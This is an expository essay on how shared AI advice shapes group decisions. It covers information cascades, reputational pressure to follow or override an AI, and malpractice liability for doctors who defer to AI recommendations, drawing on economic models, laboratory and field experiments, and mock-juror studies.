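*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Restaurant A is very slightly more likely to be the better one, and each person also has a private signal. Of the 100 signals, 99 favor B, but the person whose signal favors A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's signal favors B, which cancels out the first person's, so she relies on A's slight initial advantage and goes there too. She would have gone to A whatever her signal was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. He reasons the same way, as does everyone after him, and all 100 eat at A. If the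 second person had followed her own signal, the third would have known of two signals for B and one for A, and everyone from then on would have gone to B.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often people who decide one after another settle on the wrong choice. Suppose doctors decide in turn whether to adopt a treatment that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier doctors chose but not why.

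1. Ann follows her own signal, so her choice reveals it.
2. Bob makes the same choice as Ann if his signal agrees with hers. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin.
3. If Ann and Bob made the same choice, Carol copies them whatever her own signal is, because Ann's signal supports that choice and Bob's probably does too. If they chose differently, their signals cancel out and Carol is in the position Ann was in.
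4. Once Carol copies, her choice reveals nothing. The next doctor knows only what she knew, and copies too.

This is an *information cascade*, a run of decisions in which each person rationally ignores their private signal because public information outweighs it. With these numbers, the doctors settle on the right choice about 75% of the time, however long the queue gets. If they could see one another's signals, doctors far enough down the queue would be almost certain to choose correctly.

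People in this model get their evidence without effort or expense, and none of them is protecting a reputation or trying to fit in. Some real cases look similar. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites research on transplant queues, where patients refused good kidneys because earlier patients had refused them.

A little extra information can break a cascade, because the cascade is based on one or two people's evidence. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when signals are right 75% of the time, the 1,000th person has an 81% chance of being in a correct cascade. That chance rises to 86% if the public learns an average of one extra signal along the way, and to 98% if it learns ten.

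### Adding an AI that everyone sees

Lu and colleagues add an AI prediction that everyone in the queue sees. An AI that is right 90% of the time weighs as much as about 2.6 private signals that are right 70% of the time, as in the earlier example of eleven people and one adviser. Suppose the AI advises against the treatment and Ann's signal favors it. The chance that the AI is right is then

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%,

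so she follows it. She would also have followed it if her signal had agreed, so her choice tells Bob nothing and he faces the same decision. No private evidence ever enters the record. The same thing happens whenever the AI is at least as accurate as one person's signal, provided that people settle ties in the AI's favor.

If a thousand doctors agree with the AI, the odds that they are right are still 9 to 1, the same as for the AI alone. A reader who mistook ten of those doctors for independent judges would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1.

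If the AI is instead less accurate than one person, Ann follows her own signal. If her signal agrees with the AI, the two together outweigh Bob's signal, and everyone after her copies their answer. If it disagrees, Bob follows his own signal too, and if he also contradicts the AI, everyone after him copies Ann and Bob. When the AI is wrong, there is a 30% chance that Ann's signal supports it and a 49% chance that both signals contradict it. In the other 21% of cases, Ann's and Bob's signals cancel out, and the next person faces the same choice Ann did. The group therefore corrects a wrong AI 49/79, or 62%, of the time. By the same reasoning, it keeps a correct answer from the AI 89% of the time.

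The table applies these results to people whose own signals are right 70% of the time. In the last column, everyone gives the AI less weight than their own signal, however accurate the AI is.

| AI's accuracy | Wrong AI answers that the group corrects | Later people who are right | Later people who are right if all treat the AI as a weak clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 75% | – |
| 60% | 62% | 78% | 78% |
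| 69% | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 71% | 0% | 71% | 81% |
| 80% | 0% | 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 0% | 90% | 86% |

When the AI's accuracy rises from 69% to 71%, the group's accuracy falls from 80% to 71%, which is worse than having no AI. Lu and colleagues calculate that following the AI at once is better for the group than treating it as a weak clue only if the AI is right at least about 84.5% of the time. The same problem can arise without AI. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues warned that health authorities could do more harm than good by publishing sketchy early findings, and used oat bran as an example.

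At 90% accuracy, the group does better with the AI than without it, and is harmed only in the 10% of cases in which the AI is wrong. As the AI improves, these cases become rarer but harder to correct. Suppose a few people always act on their own signals, and everyone knows who they are. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the next person's own evidence can affect her choice only after two of these people have contradicted the AI and none has supported it. It takes four such people at 97% accuracy and five at 99%, compared with one in Banerjee's restaurant example.

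### Do people really ignore their own evidence?

People often follow the crowd in laboratory experiments on cascades. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) privately showed each participant one draw from an urn, then had participants guess in turn which of two urns was in use. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow them.

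But people hold on to their own signals longer than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 experiments and found that the average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. A player who cared only about being right would do so at anything above even odds. Players failed to follow others in most of the cases where following was the better choice.

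That estimate was probably too high. Weizsäcker worked out the best choice partly from how often signals happened to be right in the data, so he counted some bad luck as bad judgment. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, redid the analysis with the signals' true accuracy, using about 30,700 decisions. People followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, up from Weizsäcker's 44%, and the odds they needed before following were closer to 1.6 to 1. They still earned 87% of what they could have earned in those situations. The bias also doesn't appear everywhere. In *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck found that when nobody could see earlier decisions not to act, people ignored their own signals and declined to invest when, in theory, they shouldn't have.

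If people treated an AI as they treat other players, this stubbornness would help the group. With private signals that are right 70% of the time, someone who needs odds of 2 to 1 against their own signal before abandoning it would follow the AI only if it were right more than 82% of the time, and someone who needs 1.6 to 1 would follow it above about 79%. Both would keep using their own evidence over most of the range of AI accuracy in which following the AI harms the group. But both would follow an AI that is right 90% of the time, so the bias would make no difference there.

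Lu and colleagues reanalyzed a 2022 experiment with an actual AI, in which 538 people judged whether news stories were real or fake. There were 480 groups of 11, and each person saw the verdicts of those before them. A third of the groups had no AI. Another third saw the AI's prediction before forming an impression of the story, and the rest saw it only after recording a first judgment. The AI was right on 75% of the stories, while people judging alone were right about 51.5% of the time.

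Under the model, the AI's verdict should have counted as much as about 18 private impressions, so everyone should have followed it. But the first person's verdict matched the AI's only about 65% of the time. In groups that judged before seeing the AI's verdict, the average person gave it about half the weight of their own impression, but 3.5 times the weight of one earlier person's verdict. In groups that saw the AI's verdict first, it had about six times the weight of one earlier person's verdict. Among people who judged first, about 20% gave the AI enough weight to follow it at once, 46% clearly favored their own impression, and the rest were hard to classify.

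Holding on to their own impressions did these groups little good, because those impressions contained so little evidence. When the AI was right, the majority was right in 71% of the groups that saw it. When the AI was wrong, this fell to 33–38%, compared with about 54% in groups without AI. Overall, the majority in groups that saw the AI was right 61–62% of the time, so they would have done much better by copying it.

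The experiment also doesn't fully match the model, which assumes that people's impressions are unrelated. Verdicts clustered strongly by story, and about a third of groups settled against the AI whether or not it was right, so people probably found the same stories convincing. These participants also trusted the AI far less than the film-trivia participants did, so applying the weights to other tasks is risky.

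### Getting evidence into the record

Paying people more for correct decisions doesn't stop a cascade, because someone who ignores her own signal is already making the choice most likely to be right. A bonus for accuracy gives her another reason to follow the AI. Ignoring her signal hurts the people who decide after her, because they never learn what she knew. Banerjee calls this the herd externality.

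Overconfidence can work where such a bonus fails. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a model by Bernardo and Welch in which a few people overrate their own signals, so their choices keep revealing evidence. In the example without AI, if everyone knows that Bob always follows his own signal where others would toss a coin, the group's chance of ending up right rises from 75% to 81%. Bob is no less likely to be right himself, because the evidence was evenly balanced. With a 90% AI, someone who always followed their own signal would be right only 70% of the time, and it would take at least two such people to make any difference.

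Asking people for their judgment before they see the AI's answer, and then letting them follow the AI if they want, records their private evidence without requiring anyone to make a worse decision. Suppose eleven people each write down a judgment before they see the AI's answer or one another's, and then decide however they like. If their errors are unrelated, combining the eleven judgments with the AI's answer, all properly weighted, gives the right answer 96% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. When the AI is wrong, the combination corrects it 79% of the time. With 25 people, the combination is right 99% of the time.

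Keeping the advice from the first few people altogether leads to more mistakes early on. Both 1992 papers suggest something similar for ordinary cascades, where a group could do better if its earliest members couldn't see one another's choices. In the AI example, eleven people working without advice would make 2.2 extra mistakes between them on average. Each later user would gain about six percentage points in accuracy from the improved record, so it would take about 37 of them to make up for those mistakes. Delaying the AI's advice isn't enough on its own, because the early users will copy one another unless their choices are hidden too. Some courts have long dealt with a similar problem through the order of voting. In the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, the most junior judges voted first.

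The news experiment gives only weak support for judging first. Lu and colleagues conclude that people rely more on the AI when they see it first, because its verdict then carried as much weight as six earlier verdicts instead of 3.5. But most of that difference seems to come from people giving less weight to one another, not more to the AI. The majority was also right nearly as often under either order. When the AI was right, the majority was right in 85 of 120 groups under each order. When the AI was wrong, the majority was right in 15 of 40 groups that judged first and 13 of 40 that saw the AI first. However, later participants saw only final verdicts, so the experiment didn't test whether a record of first judgments helps the people who read it.

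The study did show that judging first preserves evidence. The researchers could measure private impressions cleanly only in the groups that recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's advice. In the other groups, the AI had already influenced the first judgment, and nobody could separate that influence from people's own impressions afterward.

The main drawback of judging first is the effort it takes. Reading a scan before seeing the AI's answer takes time that the AI was supposed to save, and a doctor who will see that answer a minute later has little reason to look hard. If she guesses, her recorded judgments contain almost no evidence.

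Asking for probabilities would avoid some of this loss. After seeing a 90% AI, a person whose own signal agrees with it should be about 95% sure of its answer, and one whose signal disagrees should be about 79% sure. Both would give the same yes or no, but anyone who read the percentages could tell their signals apart. Cascades generally don't form when people can adjust their actions by small amounts to reflect their evidence, according to a 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues. But adding just one more option can backfire. In one of the survey's examples, with signals that are right 70% of the time and penalties that grow with the square of the error, the first person chooses a middle option whatever her signal is. A "not sure" button could hide evidence in the same way.

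Another approach is to give each user a different AI. Lu and colleagues simulated groups in which some people trusted the AI too much and others too little. Replacing one shared AI that was right 85% of the time with independent AIs of the same accuracy raised the group's accuracy from 85% to 99%. The gain would be much smaller with real models, because their errors overlap heavily. Lu and colleagues also simulated calling in an expert whenever a group was slow to agree, since agreement takes longer when the AI is wrong. In the same groups, this raised the share of wrong AI answers that the group corrected from 19% to only 31%, because the more trusting users usually followed the AI before the group was slow enough to trigger the call.

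## Does concern for reputation make people follow AI or override it?

In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence because the advice is more likely to be right. At work they also care how a decision will look to a boss, a client or a future employer, so they may follow AI advice they think is wrong or reject advice they think is right.

### Being wrong together

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy one another's investments and ignore their own good evidence because they care about their reputations. This is *reputational herding*, which means following others, or an AI, because a mistake looks less bad when it is shared. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, explains the underlying assumption that able people all see part of the same truth, while less able people see unrelated noise. Some investments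 fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen, so able people sometimes make the same mistake. An evaluator who sees two people agree therefore has some reason to think both are able, even if they turn out to be wrong.

An AI can take the place of the first manager. In an invented example, a manager must approve or reject a project that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Her boss thinks there is a 50% chance she is able. An able manager's evidence is right 80% of the time and a less able manager's is a coin toss, but she doesn't know which kind she is. There is a 50% chance the AI is good at this kind of problem, in which case its answer matches an able manager's evidence, even when that evidence is wrong. Otherwise its answer is a coin toss.

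The boss sees the AI's advice and the manager's decision, and later learns which decision was right. If he assumes that she acted on her own evidence, Bayes' rule gives him these new estimates of the chance that she is able:

| | She was right | She was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She followed the AI | 65% | 46% |
| She overrode the AI | 53% | 13% |

The 13% is so low because an able manager and a good AI would never have disagreed. She can be able only if the AI was guessing and got lucky while she was unlucky.

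Now suppose she learns something about the project that the boss can't see, and it makes her 80% sure that the AI is wrong. If she overrides the AI, she can expect a reputation of 0.8 × 53% + 0.2 × 13% = 45%. If she follows it, she can expect 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 46% = 50%. So she follows advice that she thinks is probably wrong. A boss who realizes that managers do this will learn nothing from her agreement and leave his estimate at 50%, which is still better for her than 45%.

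This result occurs because able people's evidence overlaps with the AI's. If able people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, the boss would put her chance of being able at 62% if she was right and 29% if she was wrong, whether or not she had agreed with the AI. She would then override the AI whenever she thought it was probably wrong.

A better AI increases the pressure to follow it. If the chance that the AI is good at the problem is 90%, overriding it and being right leaves the expert with a reputation of 26%, while following it and being wrong leaves her with 62%. Once that chance passes 60% in this example, she would protect her reputation better by following the AI even if she had proof it was wrong, as long as the boss never saw the proof. Real experts and models share only some of their mistakes, so the pressure should be weaker in practice.

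Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, point out that people can herd for the sake of reputation even when able people's errors are uncorrelated. Someone who wants to look right will choose whatever answer seems most likely, much as people do in a cascade. When the errors are correlated, people also have a motive to herd so that they can share the blame.

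In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test of this kind of theory, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people who wanted to seem well informed reported more honestly when the outcome was more uncertain. They were also more honest when evaluators expected honesty. The experiment didn't involve AI, but accurate AI advice makes outcomes less uncertain, so by the same logic it should make people less willing to report contrary evidence.

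People with more reputation to lose may not be more likely to follow the crowd. In the model in *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), fund managers with good reputations may pay for their own information while those with poor reputations copy others. The paper also warns that requiring funds to disclose their holdings more often could protect investors but make copying easier.

### A boss who asks the same model

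For many decisions, nobody ever learns what the right answer was. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that workers then have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion, even if the supervisor doesn't want flattery. As the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains, an employee works to estimate some number, and the boss has a rougher estimate of the same number. If no better information ever arrives, the boss can reward careful work only by paying more when the two estimates are close.

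How far the employee can exploit this depends on how well she can guess the boss's estimate, and AI makes guessing easy. Suppose the boss asks an AI what a project will cost, and the AI's answer is typically off by $20,000. With a week's research, the employee could produce an estimate that is typically off by $10,000. If the errors are unrelated, the typical gap between the two estimates is about $22,000 (√(20² + 10²), in thousands). If she asks the same AI and hands in its answer, the gap is zero.

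She doesn't need to know which model the boss uses. Suppose she copies a different but equally accurate model, and its errors correlate with those of the boss's model at 0.56, the correlation Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models. The typical gap is then about $19,000, so copying still serves her better than a week of honest research.

If the employee copies the AI's estimate, the boss loses most of the evidence he was paying for. Her research and the AI's estimate, properly weighted, would together be off by about $9,000. The AI's estimate alone is off by $20,000, and he may take her agreement as confirmation of it. Asking for her estimate before he consults the AI doesn't help if she can predict that he will consult it later. Paying her according to how close her estimate is to the project's actual cost would help, if anyone records that cost. Prendergast finds that firms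 may otherwise do better without incentive pay, because workers then have no reason to be dishonest.

### When standing out pays

Some rewards encourage people to differ instead. If many analysts forecast a company's sales and only the closest one wins a bonus, an analyst gains little by repeating the others' forecast. In theory, forecasters in such a contest will exaggerate how their views differ from everyone else's.

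Suppose an AI forecasts sales of 100, and every analyst sees the forecast. One analyst also has her own evidence, which points to 110 and is as reliable as the AI. Her honest forecast is 105, the midpoint. But most of her rivals will be closer to the AI's number, so she has less competition if sales turn out high. By forecasting above 105, she can give up a little accuracy for a better chance of being the only analyst close to the actual figure.

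With many analysts, normally distributed errors and equally good private evidence, everyone settles on the same weight w for their own evidence. If r is the precision of the AI's forecast divided by the precision of one person's evidence (precision again being one divided by the variance of the errors), then

w = (√(1 + 4r) − 1) / (2r),

whereas the honest weight is 1/(1 + r). When r = 1, w is 0.62 instead of 0.5, so the analyst forecasts 106.2. When the AI is four times as precise as she is, w is 0.39 instead of 0.2. The better the shared forecast, the more people exaggerate their differences from it, relative to what honesty would require.

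The exaggeration does less damage than herding because it is based on real evidence. Anyone who understands the contest can work back from 106.2 to 110. But most forecasters also have a reputation to protect, which can pull them back toward the forecast everyone expects. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and bias in one model.

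### Overriding to look able

The manager in the first example didn't know how able she was. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that people who know enough about their own ability stop herding. With the numbers in that example, someone with private reasons to think she is more than 67% likely to be able would no longer ignore her own evidence to follow the first opinion. But some people with less reason for confidence would then contradict that opinion too, even when accepting it would be better.

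*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models how concern for reputation can lead workers to override AI. In the model, workers know how skilled they are, and the most skilled can outperform the AI. Ideally, these workers would rely on their own evidence and everyone else would follow the AI. But then any override would prove that a worker was skilled, so the others would start overriding the AI too, to look skilled.

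In the model's equilibrium, a less skilled worker whose evidence contradicts the AI gains equally from following it and overriding it. Suppose half the workers are right 90% of the time, the other half 55% of the time, and the AI 80% of the time. Weitzner's equations then imply that less skilled workers follow the AI in only 54% of the cases where they disagree with it. Overall, decisions are right 79% of the time, compared with 85% if less skilled workers always followed the AI and 80% if the firm used the AI alone. In Weitzner's own example, the AI is right 60% of the time, less skilled workers 55%, and more skilled workers 62%. Less skilled workers follow the AI in about 1.5% of disagreements, so the firm gains almost nothing from having it.

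These overrides also make genuine dissent harder to recognize. In the example where the AI is right 80% of the time, skilled workers are right in 69% of their overrides. When less skilled workers also override it, only 49% of all overrides are right, so a manager who sees one learns little about whether the AI is wrong.

Better AI reduces the problem as long as the best workers can still outperform it. With the same workers, if the AI is right 70% of the time, the less skilled follow it in 35% of disagreements. If it is right 89% of the time, they follow it in 67%, because overriding a more accurate AI is more likely to end in a visible mistake. Weitzner's model doesn't cover an AI that outperforms everyone. Skilled workers would have no good reason to override such an AI, so an override would no longer be a sign of skill.

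Weitzner cites two findings that fit his model. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations, and Shaffer and colleagues found that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerized advice. But judges may simply make mistakes, and the overconfidence that Agarwal and colleagues found among fact-checkers would produce the same pattern. To isolate the effect of reputation, a researcher has to change only who can see a person's use of AI.

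### When other people can see the AI use

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, ran an experiment with 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labor market. Each earned $10 for sorting 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. For each image, they chose an answer, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it. A human-resources specialist scored the workers, and a higher score gave them a better chance of a second job at twice the pay. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be if they repeated the job with the same AI.

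In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did the same task with no career at stake. Afterward, everyone joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus for answering correctly on one randomly chosen image. Half knew that the researcher would also use the call to compare their use of AI with the average.

| | Upwork job | Video call |
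|---|---|---|
| Images on which people switched to the AI's answer, use hidden | 30.5% | 44.0% |
| The same, use visible | 26.2% | 39.5% |
| Final answers that were right, use hidden | 79.1% | 80.9% |
| The same, use visible | 76.4% | 78.2% |

In both experiments, people used the AI less when someone could see them using it, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. The effect is modest, but it occurred even though no Upwork worker was as accurate alone as the AI and the workers knew that the specialist cared about accuracy.

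The extra overrides did not come from better judgment. On Upwork, workers whose AI use was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Almog also simulated the other workers rejecting a random selection of the recommendations they had accepted. In that simulation, the AI's advice raised their accuracy by 20.4 points, nearly the same as the 20.3 points it added for workers whose use was visible. Everyone's first answer was already on record, so keeping it instead of switching added no evidence. Someone who overrides an AI to look capable is not exercising the kind of independent judgment that helps other people find the AI's errors.

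The workers were right to expect a penalty. When Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers, they took off 0.36 points for each extra percentage point of AI use and added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy, even though their own pay depended on picking people who would be accurate. The penalty may be partly justified, because if two workers have the same final accuracy, the one who switched to the AI's answers less often probably had more right answers to begin with. But the second job came with the same AI, so it's unclear how much this early accuracy should have mattered.

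Workers who were reassured that the specialist already knew about their good record on the platform still avoided the AI just as much. When Almog asked workers which quality they wanted a public review to mention, 12% of those whose AI use was hidden chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 26% of the others. That result is weaker evidence, because Almog had told the second group that heavy AI use might worry future employers.

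Two features of the experiments limit how far the results apply. Participants read that the AI might miss images that people find easy, which encouraged them to think that a good worker could catch its mistakes. In the video-call experiment, the effect appeared only among participants who were not white. Almog presents this difference as exploratory because the groups were small.

Being visibly compared with a machine can change people's decisions even when the machine gives them no advice. Almog describes a study, conducted with Gauriot, Page and Martin, of professional tennis umpires. Umpires make a call first, and the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye may then publicly overrule it. These corrections made some kinds of mistake worse for umpires than others. The study found that oversight by the system can improve umpires' performance if its designers allow for how people react to public correction.

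Managers may be able to reduce the stigma of using AI. Almog also cites a study by Grimon and Mills of child-protection workers who decided which reported families to investigate. Managers encouraged the workers to consult an algorithm in team meetings and trained them to recognize what information they had that the algorithm lacked, and their decisions improved. Almog suggests that the encouragement made workers less embarrassed to use the tool, though the training could also have helped on its own.

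### What the evaluator sees

Theories differ on whether concern for reputation makes people follow AI or override it because they make different assumptions about what able people know. If able people have the same information as the AI, disagreeing with it looks like a lack of ability, but if they know more than the AI does, disagreeing looks like ability. Both effects require the evaluator to know what the AI advised. An evaluator who sees only decisions and outcomes can't tell who deferred to the AI, and will give people credit for being right.

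| What the evaluator sees | What helps a person's reputation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and outcome | Being right, which usually means following an AI that is more accurate | Weitzner's model |
| Decision and advice, but never the outcome | Matching the AI if the evaluator trusts it | Prendergast's model, extended to AI |
| Decision, advice and outcome, when able people share the AI's mistakes | Following the AI, even against good evidence | Scharfstein and Stein's model, extended to AI |
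| Decision, advice and outcome, when able people can outperform the AI | Overriding the AI some of the time | Weitzner's model |
| Accuracy and how often the person switched to the AI's answer | Switching less often | Almog's experiments |
| The evidence behind the decision | Having good evidence, if the evaluator can recognize it | Inference, not tested in these studies |

The experiments suggest that concern for reputation makes people override AI, but they used an AI that people could believe they might outperform. As AI becomes more accurate than most experts, evaluators may come to expect capable people to agree with it, and concern for reputation would then push people to follow it. Someone who found one of its rare errors would risk their reputation by reporting it.

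Hiding the AI's advice from the evaluator would remove the pressure both to follow it and to override it. Weitzner notes that this is difficult when other people in the firm run the AI, and that the firm would learn less about who is skilled. Workers can also hide their AI use. Almog cites work by Ling and colleagues in which people underreported it even in a university survey, where little was at stake. Secret use may lead to more accurate decisions, but when several people agree, their colleagues can no longer tell whether they all relied on the same AI.

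Asking people to show their evidence would make an unsupported override less impressive and a well-supported one safer. It is less obvious whether the AI should show its own reasoning. In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish two reasons for disagreeing with an AI. For example, a lawyer may have missed a clause that the AI found, or both may have read the clause and understood it differently. The lawyer can easily accept a correction about a missed clause, but accepting that the AI understands contracts better threatens the lawyer's standing.

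If the AI gives only its conclusion, the lawyer can't tell which kind of disagreement it is, and the conclusion may rest on something she missed. In the model, this makes skilled people more willing to follow the AI. Following it is then less of a sign of weakness, so less skilled people can follow it too, and decisions can become more accurate. Li and colleagues also show that an unexplained recommendation can lead people to gather more evidence, because they can't settle a disagreement by looking at what the AI cites. But if the lawyer can't see which clause the AI relied on, she will find it harder to show others where it went wrong.

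## Do liability and blame reward following the AI?

A doctor who overrides an AI and harms a patient may have to explain in court why she rejected advice that was right. If she follows the AI and it is wrong, she can at least cite the advice in her defense. *Defensive deference* means following AI advice to avoid liability or blame. Concern for career reputation can have the same effect, but liability depends on whether the decision seems reasonable, regardless of the doctor's ability.

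Suppose a doctor has to choose between two doses of a drug, and an AI recommends one of them. Either dose would cause the same injury if it were the wrong one. In this invented example, an injury costs the doctor an average of $20,000 in legal fees, lost time and higher insurance premiums if she followed the AI, and $60,000 if she overrode it.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
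| She follows it | No injury, no cost | Injury, costs her $20,000 |
| She overrides it | Injury, costs her $60,000 | No injury, no cost |

If she is 70% sure that the AI is wrong, following it costs her 0.7 × $20,000 = $14,000 on average, and overriding it costs 0.3 × $60,000 = $18,000. She does better by following it, even though she thinks this raises the patient's risk of injury from 30% to 70%. If F is the penalty for an injury after following and O the penalty for one after overriding, she gains from overriding only when her probability that the AI is wrong is above

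O / (O + F).

That is 75% here, and it would be 50% if the penalties were equal.

Unequal penalties also give her less reason to look for evidence. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a test that contradicts it has to be more than 90% accurate for her to believe the test over the AI, but more than 96% accurate to get her past the 75% threshold. A less accurate test can't change what she does, so she has no reason to run it.

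Most doctors also care about the patient. If this doctor minds an injury as much as losing $100,000 of her own money, the threshold falls to 57%. Real penalties may also be less lopsided than these. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), physicians worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI, but one psychiatrist thought a doctor who simply trusted it would be at fault if the patient died.

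### Custom and the standard of care

US malpractice law compares a doctor's treatment with the *standard of care*, which is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done. In a 2019 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this rule to eight cases, which differ in whether the AI recommends standard treatment, whether its advice is right, and whether the doctor follows it. They concluded that, whatever the AI advised, the doctor is likely to be liable only if she gives nonstandard treatment and it injures the patient.

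Doctors therefore have little legal reason to follow an AI that recommends something unusual, even if it is right. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the scholars' conclusion that the safest use of medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes." The rule protects a doctor who rejects the AI in favor of customary treatment, but not one who has evidence that both are wrong for her patient. That situation is likely if models learn from the same guidelines as doctors.

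The answer changes as AI use becomes customary. MedTech Dive reports that the scholars expect AI may eventually become part of the standard of care. A doctor who ignored its advice would then be departing from custom. This would probably happen gradually, and at different times in different specialties. US courts also tend to accept treatment that a "respectable minority" of doctors would give, so older methods would remain defensible for a while.

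In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Gerke still considers confirmatory use of AI the safest, but expects that jurors may come to see following AI as the reasonable choice. The 18 US and EU surgeons in her team's focus groups did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become part of it (Medical Economics, 2025).

English law uses a similar test. Under the *Bolam* decision of 1957, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, that opinion must also have a logical basis, so a court can in principle find a doctor negligent for an error that the whole profession shares.

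Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that English doctors are not obliged to follow an AI just because it is more accurate on average. She would require doctors to explain overriding it only if regulators had approved the tool, a national guidance body such as NICE had endorsed it, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms why it gave its answer. A doctor who blindly followed an answer that contradicted the patient's symptoms could also be negligent.

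Under Berz's proposal, a doctor who refused to use an endorsed tool at all would need evidence against it, such as biased training data, not just unease. In the earlier sepsis example, one hospital saw only four of the affected patients a year, so its doctors might have good grounds for unease long before they had such evidence.

### What mock jurors punish

Courts have decided very few negligence cases about medical AI, so most of the evidence comes from hypothetical ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor could give a standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as large. An AI recommended one of the two, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Each participant read one version and rated,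 from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The main analysis covered 1,356 people and excluded about a third of the original participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts have no lay juries for such cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. A higher rating means the decision seemed more reasonable.

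| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, following the AI's advice added 1.2 points to a doctor's rating whether or not the dose was standard, while giving the standard dose added only 0.7. So a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice was rated lower than one who followed the AI's advice to give a nonstandard dose, even though standard care is the safe choice under Price, Gerke and Cohen's reading of the law. The doctor who departed from both the AI's advice and standard care was rated lowest in all four groups.

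The order of the ratings was the same in the US results, which Tacconelli and colleagues treat as a successful replication, but the AI's support added only 0.4 points, about a third as much as in the earlier survey. The wording of the question differed slightly between the two surveys, so the drop may not mean that Americans' attitudes changed. Among German physicians, the AI's support added about 0.5 points on average, though that group was small.

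Ratings in these experiments are also an imperfect guide to legal outcomes, because most malpractice suits settle and a US judge can end a case before a jury sees it if the doctor clearly gave standard care. The experiments also leave out how likely the patient was to be harmed. A doctor who is very sure the AI is wrong lowers her chance of a lawsuit by overriding it, even if jurors would judge her more harshly should she be mistaken.

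Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes another experiment, led by Michael Bernstein, in which participants did have to pick a side. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer and was being sued. The table shows the share who sided with the patient or the patient's family, based on figures in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

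| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Missing a bleed that the AI had found was clearly worse for the radiologist than missing it with no AI involved. When the AI missed the bleed too, its involvement made no significant difference unless participants also learned how rarely its all-clears were wrong. Bernstein's explanation is that people think of AI as close to magic, and seeing error rates reminds them it can fail. That fits the 50% false-alarm rate well, but a 1% error rate makes the AI sound very good, and participants may have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if even this AI missed it. If so, making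 the same mistake as an AI will become easier to defend as AI improves.

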